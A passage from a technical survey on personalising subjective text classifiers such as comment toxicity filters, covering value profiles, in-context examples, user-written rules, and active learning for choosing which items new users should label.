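A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its probabilities for "toxic" and "not toxic", rescaled to sum to one, are an estimate of p(y | x, u). All users share the same model weights, and when a user supplies another label, the system just adds a line to the prompt.

Both prompts probably lead to the same prediction, but the examples don't show whether the person objected to the remark about prayer because it insulted religion or because it called people idiots. The description states the reason, though its writer may have guessed wrong.

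### Writing the description from labels

Most users have not written a description of their values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) generate one from a person's labels. One language model, the encoder, receives some of the labels and writes a value profile, a short text listing values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, receives the profile and a new item and predicts the label.

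They fine-tuned only the decoder, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Freezing the encoder kept the profiles in ordinary English, whereas training both models together might have turned them into a code that only the decoder could use.

The researchers trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half, so the test users were new. They split each rater's labels at random into two parts. The encoder wrote a profile from the first part, which could be as small as two labels, and the decoder predicted the labels in the second.

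#### Measuring usable information

To compare profiles with other ways of representing a user, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate decoder for each. One received only the item, another also received example labels, another a profile, and another demographics. The usable information in a representation R is the drop in held-out loss when the decoder has it:

I(R → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

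H(Y | X) is the average cross-entropy loss on test labels for the decoder given only the item, and H(Y | X, R) is the loss for the decoder also given R. Suppose the loss is 0.60 with only the item, 0.50 with example labels as R, and 0.52 with a profile written from the same labels as R. The examples then contain 0.10 of usable information and the profile contains 0.08, so the profile keeps 80% of the usable information in the examples.

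The measure depends on the decoder, since information the decoder can't use counts as zero. The percentage also doesn't measure how much information there was to keep. In this example, the profile raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label only from 0.55 to 0.59.

#### Results on six datasets

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
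| OpinionQA | Survey questions on American public opinion | 10,000 | 77 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 4,500 | 31,000 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 990 | 65,000 |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data (sample) | Toxicity of comments | 864 | 19,000 | 37,000 |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Habermas | Survey questions on British public opinion | 259 | 1,100 | 3,100 |

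On the four largest datasets, example labels contained the most usable information. Profiles contained the second most, and those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the examples. Profiles written by two smaller models helped on three of these datasets but not on DICES. Results on PRISM and Habermas followed the same pattern but were much noisier.

Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted people's answers well. OpinionQA was also the only dataset where profiles were no more informative than demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues had also found that demographics barely improved their fine-tuned models' predictions for new users.

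Only some of these results are evidence about new people judging new texts. For ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a "rater", rather than using people. In OpinionQA and DICES, everyone labelled the same items, so the decoder had trained on other people's labels for every test item. The toxicity sample is the closest to a deployed filter, because each comment has only about two labels. Examples and profiles both helped on that sample.

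The researchers also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They picked 100 profiles at random, calculated how well each predicted every training rater's labels, and searched for the two, four or eight that gave the lowest total loss when each rater used the best one for them. A new user gets whichever of these profiles best predicts their support labels. This works even for people who have labelled no items in common, unlike the clustering in Belay and colleagues' study.

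Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA, and eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles. On OpinionQA, one cluster was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, although the encoder had no access to anyone's politics. On DICES, one profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". These two profiles differ largely in strictness, which a personal threshold could also represent.

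Clusters kept less on the toxicity data and ValuePrism, though still at least 20%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people's reasons may vary more there, or that their search missed the best clusters. Clusters may also have done best on DICES and OpinionQA because everyone had labelled the same items, so the decoder could learn how each cluster tends to label each item without inferring it from the profile.

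#### Can people understand the profiles?

A profile is useful to its owner only if its wording affects predictions the way a reader would expect. For the action "Choosing not to get a vaccine", the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% when the profile put the collective good first. When Sorensen and colleagues asked Gemini to match pairs of profiles to the decoder's predictions, it was right between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. They chose the profiles whose predictions differed most, so ordinary pairs would be harder to match.

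A readable profile can still be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values may fit the same labels, and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. If someone flags "Anyone who prays is an idiot", the encoder might write that this person defends religion when they only dislike name-calling. The example labels remain consistent with both explanations, which may be one reason they contain more usable information than the profile.

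### Using a model as it stands or training it to use examples

Developers can put a new user's labelled examples into the prompt of an ordinary chat model, or they can first train a model on many people's labels so that it learns to use such examples. At run time, both methods adapt to the user by changing only the prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

In the second approach, each training sequence contains the labels of one person in random order. Training minimises

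−Σ_u Σ_k log p(y_uk | x_uk, earlier items and labels from u)

where y_uk is the k-th label from user u. There are no earlier labels for k = 1, so the model has to learn how people in general respond. For later labels, it also has to learn how far to move from that average. This is meta-learning, as in MAML, but the model adapts to a person by processing their labels instead of taking a gradient step.

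Suppose a model is trained on people like those in the earlier shrinkage example, and the comments are interchangeable. The estimates that minimise its loss are then the same as those from partial pooling, so it could learn the right amount of shrinkage from the data. An ordinary chat model has not been trained on these people, so its estimates may change too much in response to five labels or hardly at all.

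Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found that instruction tuning, which trains chat models to follow requests, makes them worse at adapting to examples. They compared three pretrained models, which had only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Most of the tasks required adapting to examples, such as predicting one person's survey answers. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On standard tests with right answers, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

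Instruction tuning damaged the probabilities most. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 was right only slightly less often than the pretrained version (40.4% against 42.1%). But its loss was 4.10 instead of 1.50, so it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 2% instead of 22%. A filter that hides a comment only when the model is confident would work badly with such probabilities.

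The researchers then trained the pretrained models further on data from more than 40 sources, much of it grouped by person, and tested them on tasks from other sources. This mainly improved the predicted probabilities. Loss fell in 14 of 15 comparisons with the pretrained models, but accuracy improved in only three and worsened in two.

These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025. Lowmanstone and colleagues tried using language models to fill in missing labels directly, and report that this was too expensive and no more accurate than existing methods. Newer models seem to use examples well without special training. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 Americans to choose between two lotteries 13 times and gave each person's choices to Claude Opus 4.5. Claude correctly predicted 74% of the person's next 13 choices, compared with 65% when it had no information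 about the person. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, predicted 75%.

### Results from LeWiDi-2025

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which teams work on the same data, and SemEval-2023 Task 11 was its second edition. For the third, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, added a task of predicting each annotator's labels. Jaggi and colleagues had already found that past ratings in the prompt improved predictions of toxicity, and LeWiDi-2025 compared such prompts with fine-tuned classifiers on four other datasets:

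- irony in social media replies, with 506 annotators and nine languages;
- sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6, with 872 annotators;
- whether two questions are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5, with four annotators;
- whether one statement follows from another, with the same number of annotators.

The table shows the error rate for irony and inference. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it shows the average distance from the true rating as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.156 on sarcasm is about 0.8 points.

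| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL: model trained to use examples | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa: GPT-4o with ten examples | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter: fine-tuned BERT | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most common label for everyone | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The two systems with in-context examples came first and second overall. The fine-tuned classifier did best on paraphrase and inference, where each of the four annotators had given more than 300 training labels. Irony was hard for all the systems, and only Opt-ICL was significantly better than always predicting the most common label.

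All the test annotators also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test new users, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. This matters less for DeMeVa, because its team did not train GPT-4o on anyone's labels. The model's only information about an annotator was ten labelled examples, so its scores should be a reasonable guide to how it would do for a new user. However, the team picked the ten examples from everything the annotator had labelled, usually about 29 items for sarcasm and about 120 for irony.

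#### How much came from the person's labels

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, removed parts of the winning system to find out what each contributed. The system is a pretrained Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, trained first with Spectrum Tuning and then on the competition dataset, with one person's labels in each sequence. At run time, the prompt contains as many of the annotator's training labels as fit into 3,000 tokens (word pieces), about 16 labels for irony and 29 for sarcasm.

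| Version | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 |
| Only one example from the annotator | 0.305 | 0.185 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 |
| No training on the competition dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 |
| No training of either kind | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| No training, but 27 billion parameters | 0.312 | 0.176 |

More examples clearly helped, but on sarcasm, the version with a single example achieved about two thirds of the full system's improvement over always predicting the most common label. Most of that version's improvement must have come from knowing how people in general rate sarcasm. The other 28 or so examples reduced the error by 0.15 points on the six-point scale.

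Some of this may also reflect how people use the scale. The LeWiDi-2025 results can't rule that out, because there was no baseline that predicted each person's most common rating, like the one Deng and colleagues used.

Training mattered as much as the examples. Without it, the model did worse on irony than always giving the most common label, even with 16 examples in the prompt. The trained model also beat an untrained one more than twice its size on both datasets. Training made no significant difference on paraphrase and inference, which had only 50 test items each. Sorensen and Choi suggest the model learned how to use examples, how the average person rates and what the items are like, but their experiments don't separate these effects.

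Sorensen and Choi mistakenly left annotator numbers out of the prompts on every dataset except paraphrase. In the version that also left out demographics, only the labels in the irony and sarcasm prompts could identify the annotator, yet the error barely rose. This hints that the method could work for new users, but it is weaker evidence than a test on new people because the model might have recognised labels it had trained on.

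Long prompts take far more computing time than a personal threshold, which takes almost none. Sorensen and Choi needed about four and a half seconds on a powerful graphics processor for each irony prediction, though they say they made little effort to speed it up.

#### Which examples to include

When a user has more labels than fit into the prompt, the system has to choose. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared two methods. The first picks examples that resemble the new item but not each other. It adds them one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

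0.7 × similarity to the new item − 0.3 × highest similarity to an example already chosen

Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to the new item and 0.95 to an example already in the prompt, while another has similarities of 0.7 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.345 and 0.43, so the method selects the second candidate.

The second method draws examples at random in proportion to the person's labels. If someone calls 30% of replies ironic, three of the ten examples are replies they called ironic. With GPT-4o, the first method had a slightly lower error on irony (0.294 against 0.300), and the second had a slightly lower error on sarcasm (0.172 against 0.175). These differences are too small to justify recommending either method.

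The models picked up individual annotators' habits. One of the four paraphrase annotators often answered 0 where the others gave negative ratings. The models tended to predict 0 in those cases for that person, and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement about items that looked straightforward. For example, someone replied "How old are you?" to a post reminiscing about old Indian coins. Most annotators found the reply ironic, but the models tended to predict that everyone would agree on items like this.

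### Users who write their own rule

A user can also write the description directly. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts for a language model as ways to build a personal comment filter. Thirty-seven non-programmers spent 15 minutes on each method.

The three kinds of filter did not differ significantly in accuracy. Prompts had higher recall and F1, and reached 95% of their best F1 in about five minutes. At equal accuracy, a filter with higher recall catches more of the comments that the user wants to remove but also removes more that they want to keep. This is an improvement only if missing an unwanted comment bothers the user more than losing a wanted one.

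Participants had trouble improving their filters after the first version, whichever method they used. A prompt such as "remove insults about religion" covers many comments at once, but when it misjudges one, it isn't obvious how to reword the prompt without causing new mistakes. Some participants dealt with this by pasting misjudged comments into their prompts as examples. Participants preferred different methods in different situations.

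In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) used prompts to detect toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. A user can block a new category, unblock an existing one or extend a category to variations of the same content. They found that one example or definition was enough to change the filter in any of these ways.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the filter on posts from the social network Mastodon. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had an F1 of 88.7 on standard datasets but only 79.5 on Mastodon. The score rose to 87.5 when they replaced the examples in the prompt with Mastodon posts and added reasons for the labels. Support labels should therefore come from the platform where the filter will be used.

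However, this kind of personalisation only lets a user choose among categories whose boundaries are the same for everyone. The experiments don't show that one example reveals where a particular person draws the line between rude and toxic.

A test with newer models suggests that examples and written rules can work about equally well but produce different mistakes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave three models either the social network Bluesky's written moderation policy or examples of its past decisions, about ten for each type of violation. The table shows the results on randomly chosen posts.

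| Model | F1: policy | F1: examples | Recall: policy | Recall: examples | Precision: policy | Precision: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

With examples, Gemma 4 and GPT caught many more violations but also raised more false alarms. The company that owns the policy presumably wrote it with care, so an individual's hurried prompt might work less well.

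### When stated values and labels conflict

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what they choose. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment compared the two. After making their first 13 choices, participants wrote a prompt describing how an AI should choose for them. They could look back at those choices while writing, and could earn more if the prompt was good. Claude then predicted 71% of their later choices from the prompt, compared with 74% from the earlier choices. Two well-selected choices were as informative as the average prompt.

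The weakness seems to come more from what people write than from using written descriptions. When Claude wrote a description from each person's 13 choices, as the encoder does for value profiles, accuracy was 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. GPT-5.4 was more accurate with Claude's descriptions (74%) than with its own (71%), so it also matters which language model writes the description.

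Participants also couldn't reliably tell which method worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the better method when asked, which is not significantly more than chance.

It is less clear how far this applies to comments. Attitudes to risk are hard to put into words, but a rule like "no insults about religion" is easy to write, and prompts did well in the comment-filter study. *Drift* (2025) offers some evidence from chatbot answers. GPT-4 Turbo predicted only about 57% of PRISM users' choices when given their descriptions of themselves and their stated preferences. The shared reward models in the previous section scored 60% to 64% for new PRISM users with no personal information. The gap may mean that people's choices differ from what they say they prefer, but GPT-4 Turbo may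 also just be worse at this task.

#### Which one should a model follow?

In Ellis and Huang's data, predictions from the prompt and from past choices conflicted 25% of the time. Each question had two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each conflict. Predictions from past choices were three percentage points more accurate overall, so they must have been right in only about 56% of the conflicts, and those from the prompt in the other 44%.

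When given both kinds of information, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the companies train their models. If a developer puts both kinds into one prompt and they conflict, which one takes priority depends on the model.

Suppose a new user writes that swearing doesn't bother them, then flags the first two comments that contain it. Assume that such statements are true 80% of the time and that each label matches the person's usual answer 85% of the time, the more optimistic figure from Abercrombie and colleagues' data. The probability that the user usually tolerates swearing then falls from 80% to 41% after one flag and to 11% after two. A system that only has to predict the next label should therefore start from the statement but quickly override it when the user's labels contradict it.

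But the labels and the statement may both be accurate. The two comments may have contained swearing aimed at someone, while the user was thinking of swearing in general. A system that relied only on the labels would start hiding harmless swearing. A better description would be "tolerates swearing unless it is aimed at a person", which the system could not infer from the statement or the two labels alone.

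A user's written description and labels can also truly conflict. Someone might ask a filter never to hide political views they disagree with, then flag such views as toxic when annoyed. Their labels better predict what they will flag next, but a filter that followed those labels would hide views the user had asked it not to hide. Accuracy can't determine which to follow, because the test labels come from the same behaviour that the user may want to overrule. When the description is an instruction about what to hide, the filter should follow it, even if the model correctly predicts that the user would flag the comment.

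When a user's labels conflict with their written rule, a system often can't tell whether they were careless in writing the rule or in applying it, so it should show them the comments in question and ask. Value profiles make this possible because the user can read and edit them. Sorensen and colleagues compare the process to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements until the two fit together. They did not test it with users, and they leave the question of how decoders handle conflicting values in a profile to future work.

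## Choosing which items a new user should label

A new user may be willing to answer only ten questions before using a comment filter, and ten comments picked at random can reveal very little. In the Wikipedia comments that the Wrocław group used to test HuBi-Medium, annotators gave the label "aggressive" 18% of the time. If everyone flagged comments at that rate, a new user would flag about two of ten random comments, and one user in seven would flag none. Anybody would give most of the harmless comments the same label, so those comments wouldn't help the system distinguish this user from others. Active learning methods choose which items people should label.

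### How much one label reveals

Suppose half of all users are strict and half are lenient, and the system needs to find out which type a new user is. The information it can expect from the user's label y on item x is

I(y; t | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, t)

where t is the user's type and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a yes-or-no label with a probability p of "yes", H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain answer. H(y | x) is the entropy of the label when the type is unknown, and H(y | x, t) is the average entropy that remains once the type is known.

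| Item | Strict users who flag it | Lenient users who flag it | Entropy of the label (bits) | Information about the type (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

If the user flags item B, the probability that they are strict rises from 50% to 90%. Item C divides the population just as evenly, but each person labels it at random, so the probability stays at 50% whichever label the user gives. The entropy of everybody's labels is only the first term of the formula, so it is an upper limit on the information. An item that everyone labels the same way therefore gives no information about the user, and a contested item may not either.

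The share of people who flag an item can't distinguish B from C, because it is 50% for both. A system has to check whether the people who flag the item also flag other items. Items like C may be common among contested texts, since stable differences between people accounted for only about a fifth of the disagreement on offensiveness in Abercrombie and colleagues' data.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) turned the formula into a selection rule, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The user's unknown parameters replace the two types, and the system asks about the item for which plausible parameter values give confident but conflicting predictions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses BALD to choose questions for a single person. It scores each question by drawing 50 plausible sets of parameters, taking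 the entropy of their average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions. If half the draws predicted a flag with probability 0.9 and half with 0.1, the score would be 0.53 bits, as for item B.

Answers to different questions can also give overlapping information about the user. After one answer about item B, another item just like it is worth only 0.21 bits, because the system already has a good idea of the user's type. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that BALD was meant for choosing one item at a time, but many applications use it to choose a whole batch by adding up the items' separate scores. Ten items like B would then score 5.3 bits, although there is only one bit to learn about the user's type.

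Learning more about the user also doesn't necessarily improve predictions, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues. A question about a nurse joke might settle whether someone objects to such jokes, and BALD would score it highly even if such jokes rarely reached the filter.

### Asking about controversial texts

In *Controversy and Conformity*, Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues (2021) of the Wrocław group chose the most controversial texts, meaning those whose labels had the highest entropy. They used the Wikipedia comments, which have about ten labels each, and described each user by that person's labels on 1 to 20 texts, chosen from the roughly 93 that the user had labelled. Neither the test users nor the test comments appeared in training, so the experiment comes close to the task of a deployed filter.

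Kanclerz and colleagues found that labels on four controversial texts per user raised F1 for the aggressive class by about seven points over no personalisation. The best result, a gain of about ten points, used 18 texts and a more detailed description of each label. With that description, controversial texts worked better than random, class-balanced or highly aggressive ones at 17 of the 20 values of k, the number of texts per user. However, the study excluded anyone who had marked nothing as aggressive in the set from which these texts were chosen, which a real filter could not do.

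Their classifier was a logistic regression with no interaction between the text's vector and the user's labels. The experiment therefore shows that controversial texts help find out how strict someone is, but it can't show whether they reveal taste.

Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues (2023), in *PALS*, compared five measures for choosing texts:

- Controversy is the entropy of the text's labels.
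- Var Ratio is the share of the text's annotators who disagreed with the majority.
- Ratio Distance is the share of people who flagged the text, minus the average share for texts the user has already labelled.
- Stranger Count is the number of the text's annotators who have labelled nothing in common with the user.
- Average Minimal Conformity is based on how often the text's annotators agree with the majority on other texts, using each annotator's lower rate of the two classes.

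They added one chosen label per user at a time and retrained the model after each addition. The table shows F1 for the positive class, averaged over labels for Unhealthy Conversations.

| Dataset | 4 random texts per user | 4 controversial texts | 14 random texts | 14 controversial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia aggression | 57.8 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Wikipedia toxicity | 57.1 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 61.0 |
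| Unhealthy Conversations | 20.8 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 35.0 |

On all three datasets, labelling four controversial texts per user worked better than labelling 14 random ones. The other measures were less reliable. Ratio Distance did worse than random choice on aggression once users had labelled a few texts, and Stranger Count did worse than random choice on toxicity however many texts users had labelled.

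For a yes-or-no label, Controversy and Var Ratio must rank texts in the same order, because both rise as the votes get closer to an even split. Their results on toxicity still differed by as much as 2.2 points, so differences of one or two points between measures mean little here. The gap may come from how the software ordered the many texts with tied scores. Kanclerz and colleagues tried more than 20 measures and reported the five that worked best, which probably makes those five look somewhat better than they are.

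Part of the gain may come from better training of the part of the model that all users share, since the chosen labels trained that part too. Most of the labels in Unhealthy Conversations are rare, so a random text usually provides no positive example, whereas a contested text is one to which at least one person has applied the label. The personalised part of the model learned only a bias for each annotator, so this study too is about how strict each annotator is.

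A system can measure how controversial a text is only if other people, preferably many, have already labelled it. If one person in ten would flag a comment, five annotators still have an 8% chance of splitting three to two. In a dataset with five labels per comment, such as Kumar and colleagues', many of the comments that look most controversial could have split this way by chance. A fixed pool of a few hundred comments with 50 labels each would be a safer source of items for new users to label.

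### First questions in recommender systems

Designers of recommender systems faced this problem much earlier. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) compared ways of choosing the first films that new MovieLens users should rate. Choosing by entropy alone failed badly, because a film with just two ratings, one star and five stars, has high entropy but reveals little, and most people have never seen it. In a pilot study, two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

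The remedy was to multiply entropy by popularity, a proxy for the chance that the user has seen the film. In simulations with past ratings, this gave the lowest prediction error for a given number of films presented, though popularity alone did almost as well. *Addressing the Cold User Problem for Model-Based Recommender Systems* (2017) reached a similar result with data from a Dutch department store's web shop. Its best rule combined popularity with Gini impurity, another measure of how evenly people are divided.

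Rashid and colleagues also tried picking films similar to those the user had already rated. Users had seen many more of these, but rating 57 of them gave about the same prediction error as rating eight random films. The researchers suggest that the method kept choosing the same kind of film. If someone has rated one *Star Trek* film highly, the system can already predict their ratings of the others. A comment filter could make the same mistake if, each time a user flagged an insult, it showed them another of the same kind.

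In a live test, new users had to rate ten films from pages that listed ten at a time. They needed an average of 1.9 pages when the system chose popular films and 4.0 when it chose more informative films, using entropy multiplied by the logarithm of popularity. There should be much less extra searching with comments, because people can label a comment as soon as they have read it.

Rashid, Karypis and Riedl (2008) later developed further strategies based on information theory and tested them with live users. *Adaptive bootstrapping of recommender systems using decision trees* describes an initial interview in which each answer determines the next question. In the example with strict and lenient users, a system could ask about item B first, then ask a user who is probably strict about religious insults and one who is probably lenient about threats, instead of asking both the same ten questions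 from a fixed list.

New users may find it easier to choose between groups of items than to label single items. According to GroupLens' *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems*, new MovieLens users took more than five minutes to rate 15 films. Choosing between groups of films took less than half as long, and users found their first recommendations more useful. Predicted ratings became slightly less accurate, because a choice between groups doesn't reveal how generously someone rates. Similarly, a comment filter that asked only about categories, such as insults to religion, wouldn't learn how strict the user is, and strictness accounts for much of the known benefit of personalisation.

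### Asking where the weights are uncertain

A reward model that represents each user by weights over base functions can look for questions that would pin down those weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, do this in a system called PReF. After each choice, it re-estimates the user's weights with a shrinkage penalty. It then picks the next pair of answers, the one for which the predicted difference in score could be most wrong, given the weights that are still plausible. The size of this possible error is proportional to

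√(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s)φ_sφ_sᵀ + βI

Here φ is the difference between the two answers' base-function scores, p_s is the current predicted probability for pair s, and β is the penalty strength. The sum is over the pairs the user has already judged.

Suppose there are two base functions, for detail and formality, and β is 1. A user has judged four pairs that differed by one point in detail and not at all in formality, choosing the more detailed answer twice. The estimated weights are then zero and every p_s is 0.5, so the diagonal entries of H are 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2 for detail and 1 for formality. Another question about detail would score √(1/2), or 0.71, and one about formality would score 1, so PReF would select the question about formality.

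The rule also avoids pairs like item C. If two answers have the same base-function scores, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 for every user, so entropy is at its maximum. But φ is zero, so PReF doesn't select the pair. PReF also generates its own pairs of answers, which differ along the most uncertain combination of base functions, so it doesn't have to find suitable questions in an existing dataset.

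Shenfeld and colleagues measured how often a language-model judge preferred the personalised answer to the original model's answer. The users were simulated, and each had two traits, such as a preference for short answers. Earlier methods include VPL, which infers a hidden vector from the user's choices, and PAL, which scores answers by their distance from a point that represents the user.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
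|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Most of PReF's benefit came from the first ten answers. PReF's results are win rates for generated text, so they can't be compared with the prediction accuracies of LoRe or CoPL. They also combine the effects of the questions and the model. In the same system, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones, which is a better test of the questions.

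That saving may not carry over to people. The simulated users' tastes were simple, and the same kind of language model that produced their labels also judged the results. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each one's weights from 15 choices and tested them on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The study had no comparison group that answered random questions. Nobody received answers based on someone else's weights either, so some of the preference could come from changes that nearly everyone would like.

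### Sixteen to 128 labels from each new annotator

In *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024) tested item selection using labels from real people. They first trained a multitask model, with a head for each annotator, on all the labels from a small group. They then fine-tuned it for each new annotator on 16, 32, 64 or 128 of that person's labels.

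They compared four rules for choosing the k texts:

- Random choice draws texts without regard to their labels.
- Majority balancing takes equal numbers of texts that most of the first group flagged and didn't flag.
- The disagreement rule takes the texts on which the first group disagreed most.
- Personal balancing takes equal numbers of texts that the new annotator flagged and didn't flag.

Personal balancing, which Golazizian and colleagues call an oracle, is impossible in practice because the system would need to know the new annotator's labels before asking for them.

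They used two main datasets in which every annotator had labelled every text. One was their own collection of 2,000 Reddit posts, which 24 American undergraduates had marked as moral or non-moral in content. The other was HS-Brexit, which had six annotators. The table shows F1 with RoBERTa-base as the encoder, averaged over all annotators, including the first group, which had six people for the Reddit posts and three for HS-Brexit.

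| Rule | Moral posts, k = 16 | Moral posts, k = 128 | HS-Brexit, k = 16 | HS-Brexit, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.5 | 79.8 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Majority balancing | 78.9 | 79.3 | 42.6 | 43.4 |
| Disagreement | 78.4 | 78.8 | 42.1 | 45.0 |
| Personal balancing (oracle) | 77.7 | 78.1 | 44.3 | 47.1 |

A multitask model trained on everyone's labels scored 77.6 on the moral posts and 43.1 on HS-Brexit. Random choice beat every deliberate rule on the moral posts, and 16 random labels did almost as well as 128. Random choice also beat the oracle in 11 of 12 comparisons on the Gab Hate Corpus. One likely reason is that a random sample reflects how often the person flags texts, while a personally balanced sample is always half flags and so doesn't show how strict they are.

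HS-Brexit is different because annotators marked only 13% of tweets as hateful, so 16 random tweets contain about two hateful ones. Finding more hateful tweets seems to matter more here than preserving the person's flag rate. Among the rules a real system could use, selecting by disagreement did about a point better than random selection at k = 128 with both RoBERTa encoders, but no better with Llama 3.

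The first stage mattered far more than the choice of texts. When Golazizian and colleagues skipped it and fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained model on 16 random labels, F1 was 12 points lower on the moral posts and 23 points lower on HS-Brexit.

#### Are the new labels nearly free?

Golazizian and colleagues say that their method beats the multitask model with as little as 25% of the original annotation budget. They calculate the budget as

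budget ≈ (annotators in the first group / all annotators) × full budget

This leaves out the k labels from each new annotator, which they treat as negligible. For the moral posts, the full budget is 24 × 2,000 = 48,000 labels. Six people in the first group supply 12,000, or 25%. With k = 128, the other 18 supply another 2,304, raising the total to 29.8%. With k = 16, the total is only 25.6% and the score is nearly the same, so the claim holds up well on this dataset.

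On HS-Brexit, raising k to 128 increases the labels required from 50% to 56% of the full budget. But the largest gains there came from the oracle, which would require many more labels in practice. To find 64 hateful tweets, someone who marks 13% as hateful would have to label about 500. With three such annotators, the total would be about 72% of the full budget. At k = 16, the three practical rules all scored slightly below the multitask model trained on everyone's labels.

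A total of 128 labels may be a lot to ask of one person, even if a project can easily collect that many. It is about four times what the average annotator gave in Kumar and colleagues' data, and far more than most people would put up with when setting up a filter.

### Choosing the annotator as well as the item

A project that is still collecting training data can also choose who labels each item. Van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, describes annotator-centric active learning, which he and three co-authors introduced in 2024. At each step, the system selects some items and then one annotator for each. It can choose the annotator at random, or prefer someone who:

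- often gives the label that is rarest so far;
- has labelled texts unlike this one;
- differs most from the item's other available annotators in what they have labelled and how.

The method worked best on DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations, which has about 73 safety labels for each conversation. Choosing annotators at random used 37% fewer labels than training on all of them, and the deliberate rules used 30% to 38% fewer. Each round covered every training conversation, so the rules differed only in which annotators they chose. Random choice saved about as much as the deliberate rules, so the saving seems to come mostly from collecting labels gradually and stopping early. On two datasets with only three or four labels per item, choosing annotators had no clear advantage over ordinary active learning, which Van der Meer attributes to the small number of annotators available for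 each item.

These models predict the distribution of labels for each text, so the experiments don't show whether choosing annotators improves predictions for new users. Golazizian and colleagues came closer to testing this by checking whether predictions for new annotators were better when the first group disagreed more. They were better on the moral posts, but only under personal balancing, the rule that no real system could use. On HS-Brexit, disagreement within the first group made no significant difference under any of the four rules.

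## Whom personal models predict badly, and where prediction should stop

A user can be hard to predict because the system knows too little about them, or because they disagree with most people, which makes everyone else's labels a poor guide. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the same two explanations for why some people get poor recommendations. Collecting more labels through well-chosen questions should help with the first problem, but a user with unusual opinions may also need a model that relies less on other people's labels.

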